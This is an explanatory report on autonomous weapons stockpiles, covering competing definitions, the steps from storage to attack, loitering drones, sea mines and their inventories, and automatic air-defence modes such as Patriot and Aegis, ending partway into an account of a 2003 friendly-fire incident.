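# Autonomous weapons stockpiles and the risk of their release without human intervention

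## What an autonomous weapon is and the steps between storage and an attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have stored some kinds for decades, including sea mines that explode when they sense a passing hull and drones that circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it. More recently, armies have begun buying small armed drones by the tens of thousands. People fly most of them over a radio link, but many already carry a camera and a processor that could find a target without a pilot if someone changed the software.

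A state's stockpile consists of the weapons it holds in store or with its units, ready or nearly ready for use. A stockpile of autonomous weapons raises two separate concerns. People may launch a weapon whose software then selects a target they never meant to hit, or weapons may leave the stockpile and go into action although no authorised person gave the order. "Without human intervention" can describe both, but a safeguard against one may not protect against the other.

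### Two definitions and two hard cases

Governments have never agreed on a single definition of an autonomous weapon. Two of the most influential definitions come from the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that works to uphold the laws of war. They overlap so much that Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat them as one "standard view".

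The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...", where engaging a target means applying force to it. A weapon that needs no approval to fire is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

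The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) focuses more on how the weapon works. A person activates the weapon, which then uses force whenever readings from its sensors (heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound, radio signals) match a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. That person therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. In the words of the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, "it is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike". Neither organisation's definition requires artificial intelligence. A weapon can "select" a target without thinking, by matching a sensor reading to a stored description.

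Homing missiles are hard to classify under both definitions. Suppose a crew fires a missile at a group of warships, and its seeker switches on only when it gets near them. Nobody controls the missile for the last stretch, and the seeker selects a ship by itself. The Department of Defense still classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew follows tactics that make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view, when it switches on, are ones an operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on what the crew does, and the same missile would seem to count as autonomous if the crew fired it along a bearing with no particular ship in mind. The ICRC also excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has defined beforehand. But it would seem to include a missile that finds its own target after launch by matching signals to a profile, and Lundgren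 and Wood count anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions, among the old weapons that the standard view covers.

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense treat landmines differently. The ICRC considers a mine a rudimentary autonomous weapon because a soldier lays and arms it without knowing whose weight or movement will set it off. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, along with unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. This exclusion determines only which weapons the directive covers, not whether mines meet its definition of an autonomous weapon, and Lundgren and Wood observe that they do. An American official could therefore accurately count the autonomous weapons under the directive and leave out every mine in the inventory. The ICRC's approach is the better guide to what is in storage.

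Britain's Ministry of Defence for some years reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think this wording served a political aim. They also object to the word "can" in the American definition, because a weapon with a fault cannot select anything until it is repaired, and they would write "if properly functioning" instead. The change matters for counting stockpiles, since an autonomous drone in a depot should still count when its battery is flat. In 2026 the government experts who meet in Geneva arrived at wording close to the American definition, but limited it to lethal weapons.

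### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses a different vocabulary, which describes a person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) gives the usual meanings. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the use of lethal force. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the weapon and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches "in" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on" to supervised autonomous weapons and "out" to fully autonomous weapons.

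Sources apply these categories differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. It classifies the US Navy's Phalanx gun the same way, but the ICRC cites close-in defences, the family to which Phalanx belongs, as an example of weapons under human supervision. The term "semi-autonomous" also varies, meaning "in the loop" for the Congressional Research Service and "on the loop" in *Warfare*.

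A worse fault is that the labels ignore the time between a person's decision and the attack, which for a mine can be years. The Congressional Research Service classes "fire and forget" missiles as "in the loop" because a person identified the target, although the crew may have no way to call the missile back. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The American directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt them one by one. A human was certainly in the loop when the brigade chose the formation, but that person approved an attack on something that no longer exists in the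 same form.

How much an early decision should count is one of the main disputes in this field. American policy calls for human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not for manual control of it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues the opposite, that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control during use. The American view is reasonable for a missile that flies for a minute over open sea, but it gets weaker the longer a weapon stays active and the more civilians might come within range. The Pentagon's expectations are also shifting. In its targeting doctrine of April 2026, it foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

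### From the store to the target

It is more useful to ask, for any weapon, what the last human decision was and what the person who made it could have known at the time. Answering this requires laying out the steps between storage and an attack.

1. Authorisation: someone with release authority, the right to order a weapon into action, gives the order.
2. Arming: a crew readies the warhead and takes off the safety devices.
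3. Launch: the weapon leaves its tube, rack or launch site.
4. Activation: from this moment the weapon's own sensors and software can lead to an attack.
5. Search: the sensors sweep an area, or simply wait.
6. Comparison: the software checks what the sensors pick up against the target profile.
7. Engagement: a match that satisfies the firing rule sets off the attack.

An operator may be able to abort the attack at any point before the seventh step, but only if the link works, somebody is watching, and there is enough time to react. Without a link, only limits built into the weapon can stop it. The Department of Defense requires its systems to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator, which is possible only with a link.

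The order of the steps varies. Crews activate an air defence system before any threat appears, and the interceptor launches near the end, after the comparison. A mine continues the search and comparison steps for as long as its battery or fuze lasts. Military planners divide an attack into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and Lundgren and Wood recommend this sequence for specifying which functions of a weapon are autonomous. It works well for that, but it starts with finding a target, so it doesn't cover who released the weapon from storage.

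### One drone in three designs

When a small quadcopter carrying a camera, a radio and an explosive charge is flown by a pilot, people carry out nearly every step of the attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, counts three to six people for a single strike in Ukraine: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. Strictly speaking, this drone never reaches activation, because its software cannot bring about an attack. The pilot searches for the target, recognises it and steers the drone into it. The last human decision is the pilot's final movement of the controls, a moment before impact, and until then the pilot can pull away. If jamming cuts the link, most such drones fall or drift off course.

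With tracking software, the pilot flies the quadcopter to within sight of a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the software steers the last stretch. This is terminal guidance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls it "last mile targeting" to distinguish it from autonomy throughout an engagement. Activation comes late and covers one object. The last human decision is marking the target, typically seconds before impact. Jamming the pilot's signal after that no longer saves the vehicle, and may stop the pilot from aborting if a civilian steps into view. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, worked along these lines. By Just Security's account, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their flight and pick among targets by computer vision after the signal was lost. Picking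 among targets goes somewhat beyond terminal guidance, since the operator had chosen a group and the software could choose which aircraft in it to attack first.

In the fully autonomous design, the operator sets a search area, a time limit and a target profile, then launches the drone. It activates at once or when it reaches the area. The software then searches for targets, compares what it finds with the profile and attacks a match. The last human decision is the launch, perhaps many minutes before the explosion, and nobody has looked at the particular vehicle that the drone hits. If the designers kept a radio link, anyone watching can still abort the attack. Analysts disagree about whether any army has fielded such a drone. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U can operate this way. CSIS calls the V2U the closest anyone has come but, a few pages later, describes Russia as already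 fielding fully autonomous systems.

### What a weapon needs to attack alone

The three quadcopters could look the same from the outside. To attack without human intervention, a weapon needs a sensor, something that processes the sensor's readings, a target profile, a rule for when to fire, and a setting for what happens when the radio link fails. None of these has to be sophisticated. In a simple pressure mine, a plate is the sensor, the weight needed to push it down is both the target profile and the firing rule, and there is no radio link that could fail.

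A piloted drone usually has the first item already, because the pilot needs a camera to fly. It also has some computing power, though perhaps not enough to recognise objects in video. It lacks a profile and a firing rule, which are both software. The computer vision is close to what civilian companies build for self-driving cars, as *Warfare* notes, so militaries do not have to develop it from scratch.

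*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, proposes the target profile as the basis for defining these weapons and as the point at which rules should apply. A profile that consists of one radar's signal will match few things other than that radar. A profile for "military vehicle" based on shape could also match a civilian car, and the ICRC asks how the user can know that it will not. If developers produce the profile by machine learning, training the software on many example images, there may be no list of features for anyone to check, and even experts may struggle to explain why the software reported a match.

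Whether a drone is an autonomous weapon can depend on what it does after losing contact with its operator. Developers can program it to land, fly home, circle until contact returns, carry on towards a target the pilot has marked, or look for a new target and attack it. Only the last makes it an autonomous weapon. A United Nations panel on Libya thought it had found this behaviour in Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which went after retreating troops and supply convoys during fighting in March 2020. In the passage that Article 36 quotes, the panel said the weapons had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability" that needed no data connection to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes the description. The panel's wording describes the drones' programming but does not establish whether any of them attacked in that mode.

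### A launched weapon and a weapon nobody launched

The risk of autonomous target selection covers everything that can go wrong from activation onwards. Even after a valid order and a deliberate launch, the weapon could hit a bus, a friendly vehicle or a soldier who is trying to surrender. The Department of Defense calls the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target an "unintended engagement". Narrow target profiles, small search areas, short time limits and a working abort link reduce this risk.

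When a weapon is released that no one with the authority ordered, the failure happens earlier, at authorisation, arming or launch. A fault might send a launch command, an intruder might forge one, or an officer without the authority might give one. Software that a state had allowed to order launches might also act on conditions that its designers thought would never arise. Narrow target profiles do not prevent any of this. The useful protections are locks, codes, guards, and warheads stored apart from the weapons until needed. The ICRC maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. That seems right as a description of how armies use these weapons and as a statement of who must answer for an attack, but it does not guarantee that a launch can never happen without such a decision.

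Old weapons show that either risk can exist without the other. A mine selects its own victim but is harmless in storage until somebody lays it. Creutz describes Perimeter as a Soviet development for launching a nuclear attack and offers it as an example of autonomy by preset parameters. The risk with Perimeter is that machinery might set off the launch, and that risk would be just as great if people had chosen every target years before.

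Autonomy in target selection makes a release that no one ordered more dangerous, even if it doesn't make such a release more likely. If a thousand piloted drones received a false launch command, most would do very little damage, because each needs a crew to fly it, find a target and steer it in. Every crew member is a barrier to an attack, whether or not anyone planned it that way. Fully autonomous drones have no such barrier after launch.

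Command software might make release without human intervention more likely. The CSIS paper argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to programs that merge sensor feeds, assign targets and direct hundreds or thousands of drones at once, and that the legal definition of an autonomous weapon should cover those programs. The ICRC's definition excludes software that only advises human commanders. That distinction holds as long as a commander actually decides. Once a program can both pick a target and send the launch command to a drone in its box, authorisation is also automatic.

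### Why a count of drones is not a count of autonomous weapons

Published figures for drones usually cover orders, deliveries or use. The CSIS paper reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but this reveals little about how many are in storage on a given day. Even a perfect inventory would not show how many of the drones could attack without human intervention, which is harder to determine.

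Many of them are software-convertible: a person flies them, but their hardware would let them select targets after a change of software. Others already have the software, but their users are instructed not to use it. Just Security describes the Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, as drones that can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each attack, which would put the human in the loop. Such a drone is plausibly autonomous by capability, but not by the way its users run it. A new order could therefore change the classification of every Altius in the inventory overnight, without anyone handling the drones.

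An American directive generally requires senior Pentagon officials to approve any modification that turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one. It also calls for autonomous weapons to be quickly reprogrammable, so that engineers can correct bad behaviour soon after they notice it. This is sensible, but it also makes a drone's purpose quick to change.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether a weapon can attack without human approval. Arms control treaties have mostly covered things an inspector can see and count, such as launchers, aircraft and warheads. An inspector who opened a box of quadcopters would find the same camera, processor and explosive charge whether or not the software included a firing rule. To learn more, the inspector would have to read the code, which few states would allow, and the owner could load a different version the next day. Rival intelligence services can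 watch how drones behave under jamming. A drone that keeps attacking after losing its link may be selecting its own targets, but it could also be completing an attack on a target that a pilot had marked, and the two are hard to tell apart from a distance. UN investigators had a documented battle to study in Libya, and whether drones attacked autonomously there is still disputed. Sellers add to the confusion because, as Just Security remarks, defence contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms help them win contracts.

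A software update alone cannot make a drone autonomous if its processor cannot run image recognition, so inspecting components could give a rough maximum for the number of convertible drones in a stockpile. The minimum number of autonomous weapons is much harder to establish. For most countries, it includes only the few weapons that never had a pilot, mainly mines and radar-hunting drones.

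## Sea mines and radar-hunting drones: the oldest stocks

Sea mines make up nearly all the autonomous weapons that states are known to hold. Navies have stored them for well over a century, and published estimates put the world's total in the hundreds of thousands. Radar-hunting drones date from the 1980s and are far less common.

### How an influence mine works

The oldest common design, the contact mine, floats below the surface on a cable and explodes when a hull or anything else hits it hard enough. In April 1988 the American frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian contact mine of a First World War design. The blast tore a 15-foot hole in the hull and injured ten sailors, according to *The Mine Gap* (2026), an essay from the American think tank FPRI.

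An influence mine can detonate without touching a ship. It usually lies on the seabed and senses ships passing overhead. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving hull lowers the water pressure beneath it. Simple mines fire on one of these signals, while more selective ones require two or three within a set time, which makes it harder for a minesweeper to set them off by towing a magnet or a noisemaker. Pressure is the hardest signal to fake, because the sweeper would have to displace about as much water as a real ship.

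Before laying a mine, the crew sets an arming delay, which keeps the firing circuit disconnected for hours or days so that the minelayer can get away. The mine becomes active when the delay ends. Some mines also have a ship counter, which lets a set number of ships pass before the mine will fire. National Security Journal's *China Can Stop $13,000,000,000 U.S. Navy Aircraft Carriers near Taiwan* points out that this makes a mined lane look clear. The counter does not improve the choice of target, because the mine explodes under whichever matching ship comes next.

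Many modern mines have a timer, and when it runs out the mine either blows itself up or neutralises itself by draining its battery or breaking the firing circuit. A neutralised mine still contains its explosive, and if the timer fails the mine may stay live until the battery dies. The Finnish influence mine Blocker, for example, can wait for two years at depths of up to 200 metres, according to Marine Technology News' *In the Navy* (2023).

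Better electronics can narrow a mine's target profile. The trade publication Breaking Defense describes mines that can distinguish between types of ship and wait for just one, such as aircraft carriers or oil tankers. Most tankers are civilian ships, so a narrow profile protects civilians only if the person who wrote it intended to spare them.

### CAPTOR and its successor

The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), in service from 1979 to 2001, had a much narrower profile than most mines. It was a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed, with sonar that listened for submarines. VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page from an American patrol squadron's association, describes how it worked:

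1. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine in deep water, where an anchor held it in place.
2. An arming delay ran out.
3. Passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, monitored the surrounding water.
4. The mine's computer classified what the sonar picked up, and ignored surface ships and the acoustic signatures of friendly submarines.
5. If the sound matched a hostile submarine, the capsule released a Mark 46 torpedo.
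6. The torpedo followed the noise to the hull and exploded.

The torpedo could travel about 7 kilometres, so one CAPTOR covered far more water than a mine that a ship must pass over. The last human decision was to lay the mine, possibly months before it attacked. A fishing boat would not have matched the target profile, but a neutral country's submarine might have. A submarine's class is easier to identify from its acoustic signature than its owner is, and Russia has sold Kilo-class submarines to China, India and Iran. Commanders could reduce this risk mainly by choosing where to lay the mines.

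The intended replacement is Hammerhead, which works the same way but uses the newer Mark 54 torpedo. Scott's *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* reports that the Navy asked for five prototypes, with an option on up to 80 more. The stock will grow slowly. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Underfunded Mine Warfare Arsenal Is a Problem* reports that the Navy requested 27 Hammerheads for fiscal year 2025, at about $1.1 million each, with three to be delivered each month.

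The Navy wants an uncrewed submarine to lay Hammerhead, so no sailor would need to be present when the mine enters the water. People would still have to load the submarine and order its mission. Marine Technology News reports that Hammerhead can also communicate, and budget documents suggest that another American mine in development will accept remote commands sent by sound. Commanders might then be able to switch off a minefield they no longer wanted, which they cannot do with most older mines. But an enemy might forge the command, and the same link could presumably also switch on a dormant mine.

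### How many mines states hold

Governments rarely publish their mine inventories. The estimates below come mainly from Marine Technology News, FPRI, Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran’s Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Get Serious About Countering China's Mine Warfare Advantage* (2023).

| Country | Estimated mines | Source and year |
|---|---|---|
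| Russia | perhaps 125,000 | U.S. Naval Institute, 2023 |
| Russia | up to 250,000 | Marine Technology News, 2023 |
| China | 50,000–100,000 | U.S. Naval Institute, 2023 |
| China | 80,000 | Marine Technology News, 2023 |
| North Korea | 50,000 | Marine Technology News, 2023 |
| United States | fewer than 10,000 | U.S. Naval Institute, 2023 |
| Iran, early in the 2026 war | 2,000–6,000 | FPRI, March 2026 |
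| Iran, before US strikes | around 8,000 | US Central Command, in Bloomberg Government, May 2026 |

These figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. The two estimates for Russia differ by a factor of two. The figure of 50,000 for China comes from a Chinese article that three professors at the US Naval War College quoted in 2009. Breaking Defense reported that the mine-warfare specialist Scott Truver thought it far too low and suggested 100,000. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026), which one of the three professors gave to a congressional commission in March 2026, describes China's inventory as large and diverse but gives no number. National Security Journal's article on the American arsenal gives a combined total of 261,000 for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is exactly the sum of 80,000, 125,000, 6,000 and 50,000, so it probably combines the usual estimates and is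 not an independent check on them.

Estimates of Iran's mine stockpile conflict. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told lawmakers in May 2026 that more than 700 airstrikes had destroyed over 90% of Iran's mines. Ninety per cent of 8,000 is 7,200, which is more than FPRI's highest estimate of the whole stockpile, so either the outside estimates were too low or the American count is too high.

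The American figure is uncertain for a different reason. Most US mines are Quickstrikes, which are ordinary 500- to 2,000-pound bombs with a sensor kit attached. The Navy could therefore make more mines quickly if it had more kits, much as an army could add to its stock of autonomous weapons by installing new software on drones it already has.

Stockpiles also include old mines. Taiwan Security Monitor found no reliable estimate of how many mines Taiwan has, but it reported that the Taiwanese navy was still training in 2024 with a contact mine designed in 1917.

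### The Hague rules of 1907 and the Strait of Hormuz

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies laid contact mines, and some broke loose and went on sinking civilian vessels after the peace. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII of 1907, probably the first treaty to limit a weapon that attacks without a further human decision. It concerns "automatic submarine contact mines" and sets these main limits:

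- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- States may not lay mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping.
- States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. They must do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time and, once nobody is watching over them, announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.
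- After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

The convention limits how long a mine may stay dangerous and where states may lay it, and it requires warnings. It does not require a mine to tell a warship from a ferry, which no contact mine could do. The limit on where mines may be laid covers only those meant solely to stop trade, and a navy can nearly always name another military purpose. A state can also cite "military needs" to delay a warning for as long as the war lasts. The convention applies only if every state in the war is a party to it, and its wording leaves out influence mines, which came into wide use only in the Second World War. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that a group of experts published in 1994, extends similar limits to mines in general, but it is not a treaty.

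The war over the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed why the duties to warn of mines and remove them matter. Iran's Revolutionary Guards laid mines in the strait in the spring, only a few dozen by FPRI's account in March. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that American forces needed four and a half months to clear the two main transit routes. Three days before the US announced that it had finished, Iran's deputy foreign minister said that only Iran knew where the mines were. The two sides were still arguing in late October, when US Central Command denied Iranian media claims that commercial ships were hitting mines, according to Gulf News' *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'*.

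A strait can close without any attack if shipping companies believe it is mined. Scott Savitz, a mine-warfare specialist interviewed in RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), says that "the number of mines you need to create an effective minefield is zero". A state therefore has a reason to keep its minefields secret, or even to exaggerate them, which is the opposite of what the convention calls for.

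### Harpy, and how the Harop brought back an operator

Israel Aerospace Industries began developing the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition that crews launch from canisters on a truck, with a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. According to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the drone flies to a set area and listens for radio frequencies that its users specified in advance. If it detects a match, it homes in on the source and destroys it without immediate supervision by an operator. The manufacturer advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous".

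A radar signal is a narrow target profile, but the drone cannot tell from it what stands next to the radar. Airports and ships also use radar, so civilians' safety depends on how closely the frequencies stored in the drone match those of the targeted military radar. Defenders can also switch their radar off at any moment, leaving the drone with no signal to match.

A Harpy that finds no target comes down when its fuel runs out. The crew can program a later version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area instead. Ditching is safer for anyone on the ground. A secondary target may have been a sound choice at launch, but the drone could reach it hours later, after civilians have moved in.

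Besides Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have bought the Harpy. Figures for how many each country holds are hard to find. Taiwan's program is better documented. Its state weapons institute planned to build 104 Chien Hsiang drones, which analysts call a near-copy of the Harpy, though the institute says the resemblance is coincidental. According to media reports, the Chien Hsiang can break off its dive and resume circling if the target radar goes silent.

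Israel Aerospace Industries later developed the Harop, which has a camera and a two-way data link. An operator can watch the picture, pick a target and call off the attack. The camera also lets the drone attack targets that emit no signal, including a radar that has just stopped transmitting. The company's Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, can reportedly attack a transmitting radar by itself, but an operator guides it by camera against anything that is not transmitting.

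Many later loitering munitions work more like the Harop. Their operators reportedly have to authorise each strike and can abort it, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the companion report to Watts and Bode's catalogue. So designers gave the operator a larger role when they widened the targets from radars to things easier to confuse with civilian objects. It is uncertain whether armies always use the weapons this way. Watts and Bode warn that some may have dormant autonomous features, and that outsiders cannot know whether anyone has put these into service.

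### Anti-tank munitions with their own sensors

Some artillery shells and bombs release small munitions above a group of vehicles. Each one scans the ground as it falls, usually for heat or a radar echo, and fires a metal slug at the first thing that matches an armoured vehicle. The search covers a small area and lasts seconds. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) groups these sensor-fuzed munitions with guided munitions, whose autonomy it describes as debatable because people assign their targets in advance. But a gunner who fires at a column doesn't choose which tank each munition hits, so sensor-fuzed munitions are a borderline case.

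The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits some weapons that choose their own targets, provided they contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms so that it cannot stay dangerous for long.

British Brimstone missiles can search a larger area for armoured vehicles. SIPRI reports that they can reject buses and cars by their radar image, but that the operator must still check beforehand whether civilians or friendly forces might be in the area.

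### Do these weapons show that autonomy is nothing new?

For generations, armed forces have used weapons that select their own targets, and defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that new ones therefore raise no new problem of principle. Wood and colleagues cite the Harpy and the American Shrike, an anti-radar missile, as evidence that autonomous target selection is not a new capability. They also say that early autonomous weapons were simple and constrained, and that AI could allow longer and more open-ended missions.

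The usual reply is that people tolerated the old weapons because their target profiles were narrow and few civilians were nearby. This fits CAPTOR, which attacked only submarines, and it fits the Harpy reasonably well. It does not fit the contact mine, which will sink a ferry as readily as a destroyer. Hormuz also had heavy civilian traffic before the war, when about a fifth of the world's crude oil passed through it.

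Land mines are a harder precedent for both sides. An anti-personnel mine has about the broadest target profile possible, since the weight of any foot can set it off, and armies laid millions of them where people live and farm. Most states have joined a 1997 treaty banning these mines, although several European countries have recently left it. Defenders of autonomy who cite the history of mines also have to accept the record of land mines.

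The precedents therefore support autonomy under particular conditions, which each new weapon has to meet on its own. A drone that uses image recognition to hunt for "vehicles" near a town is much more like a land mine than a Harpy. Its advantage over a mine is that it usually stays in the air for minutes or hours, while a mine can kill someone years after the war. But the shorter duration does not protect someone who is driving a van nearby during that time.

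People have to prepare a mine, load it and drop it in the water, which gives a navy many chances to stop a release that nobody ordered. Drones may not have the same safeguard. For mines, it is weaker where many crews can lay them. According to the Stimson Center, Iran hid its minelaying boats in tunnels and caves along its coast. China could use its coast guard, maritime militia and requisitioned civilian ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. A single boat's crew could then start a minefield against orders, though only with the mines on board.

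A Harpy is kept in its launch canister on a truck. Once the crew has loaded a target profile and readied the drone, a single command launches it to search for targets.

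## Air defences in automatic mode: Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Someone has to launch each Harpy, but the crew of an air-defence system can switch on an automatic mode before any threat appears. The system then fires by itself at whatever meets preset criteria, while people watch and can stop it.

The US Army's Patriot is a truck-mounted system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that defends a ship at short range.

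The number of batteries, each with a radar, a control station and launchers, is a better measure of a state's autonomous firepower than the number of interceptor missiles in store. A Patriot missile in its canister cannot attack anything until a crew connects it to a radar and a control computer, and a setting determines whether that computer needs permission to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted up to 40 American and 22 allied Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

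### Why the automatic mode exists

Ballistic missiles leave air-defence crews little time to decide whether to fire. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein. The crew has only part of that time, because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it. If many missiles arrive together, operators who have to approve every shot may not keep up.

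In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, reports being told by a contractor's engineer that the firing logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft are common and harder to tell from threats.

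When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Scientists still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. By 2002 it was instructing crews to use automatic engagement by default.

### How a crew sets the limits

Aegis operators control the computer through "doctrine statements", rules that trigger an automatic action when a target meets certain conditions. These can include the target's location, course, speed, radio emissions and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which prompts friendly aircraft to send back a code. A rule might cover anything that approaches the ship in one sector above a set speed without a friendly reply.

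Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the settings of Aegis and Patriot. The table simplifies their comparison.

| What the computer does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shows tracks for a person to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
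| Picks out threats, but leaves firing to a person | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires at threats that meet the criteria unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

An Aegis crew can switch on the identification rules separately, so the computer sorts tracks while people decide whether to fire. Patriot operators have less control. Hawley describes the system's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which a person can influence an engagement once it begins.

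Phalanx defends a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past its other defences. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, from a US Navy training manual, describes it as essentially a stand-alone weapon with an automatic and a manual mode against air targets. Some ships also have a system that coordinates several sensors and weapons. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, from the same training material, this coordinating system either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself.

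Commanders outside the battery or ship set further limits through weapons control orders. According to Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*, crews under "weapons free" may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only when under attack or on a formal order. An order to hold fire stops an engagement under way, and Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows commanders to delegate control of these orders down to the tactical level.

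The launcher must also be ready before a ship can fire. A Navy course slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a state in which a ship may have automatic engagement selected but cannot fire until operators take further steps. These steps give people another chance to intervene, provided they know what will happen when they take the last one.

### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado just before 3 a.m. local time, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and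 got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, which means a person approved the shot. The rules of engagement allowed the shot as self-defence.

The computer's target profile for anti-radiation missiles was based on the many types available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check only the encrypted IFF code, because nobody had loaded the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could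 reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

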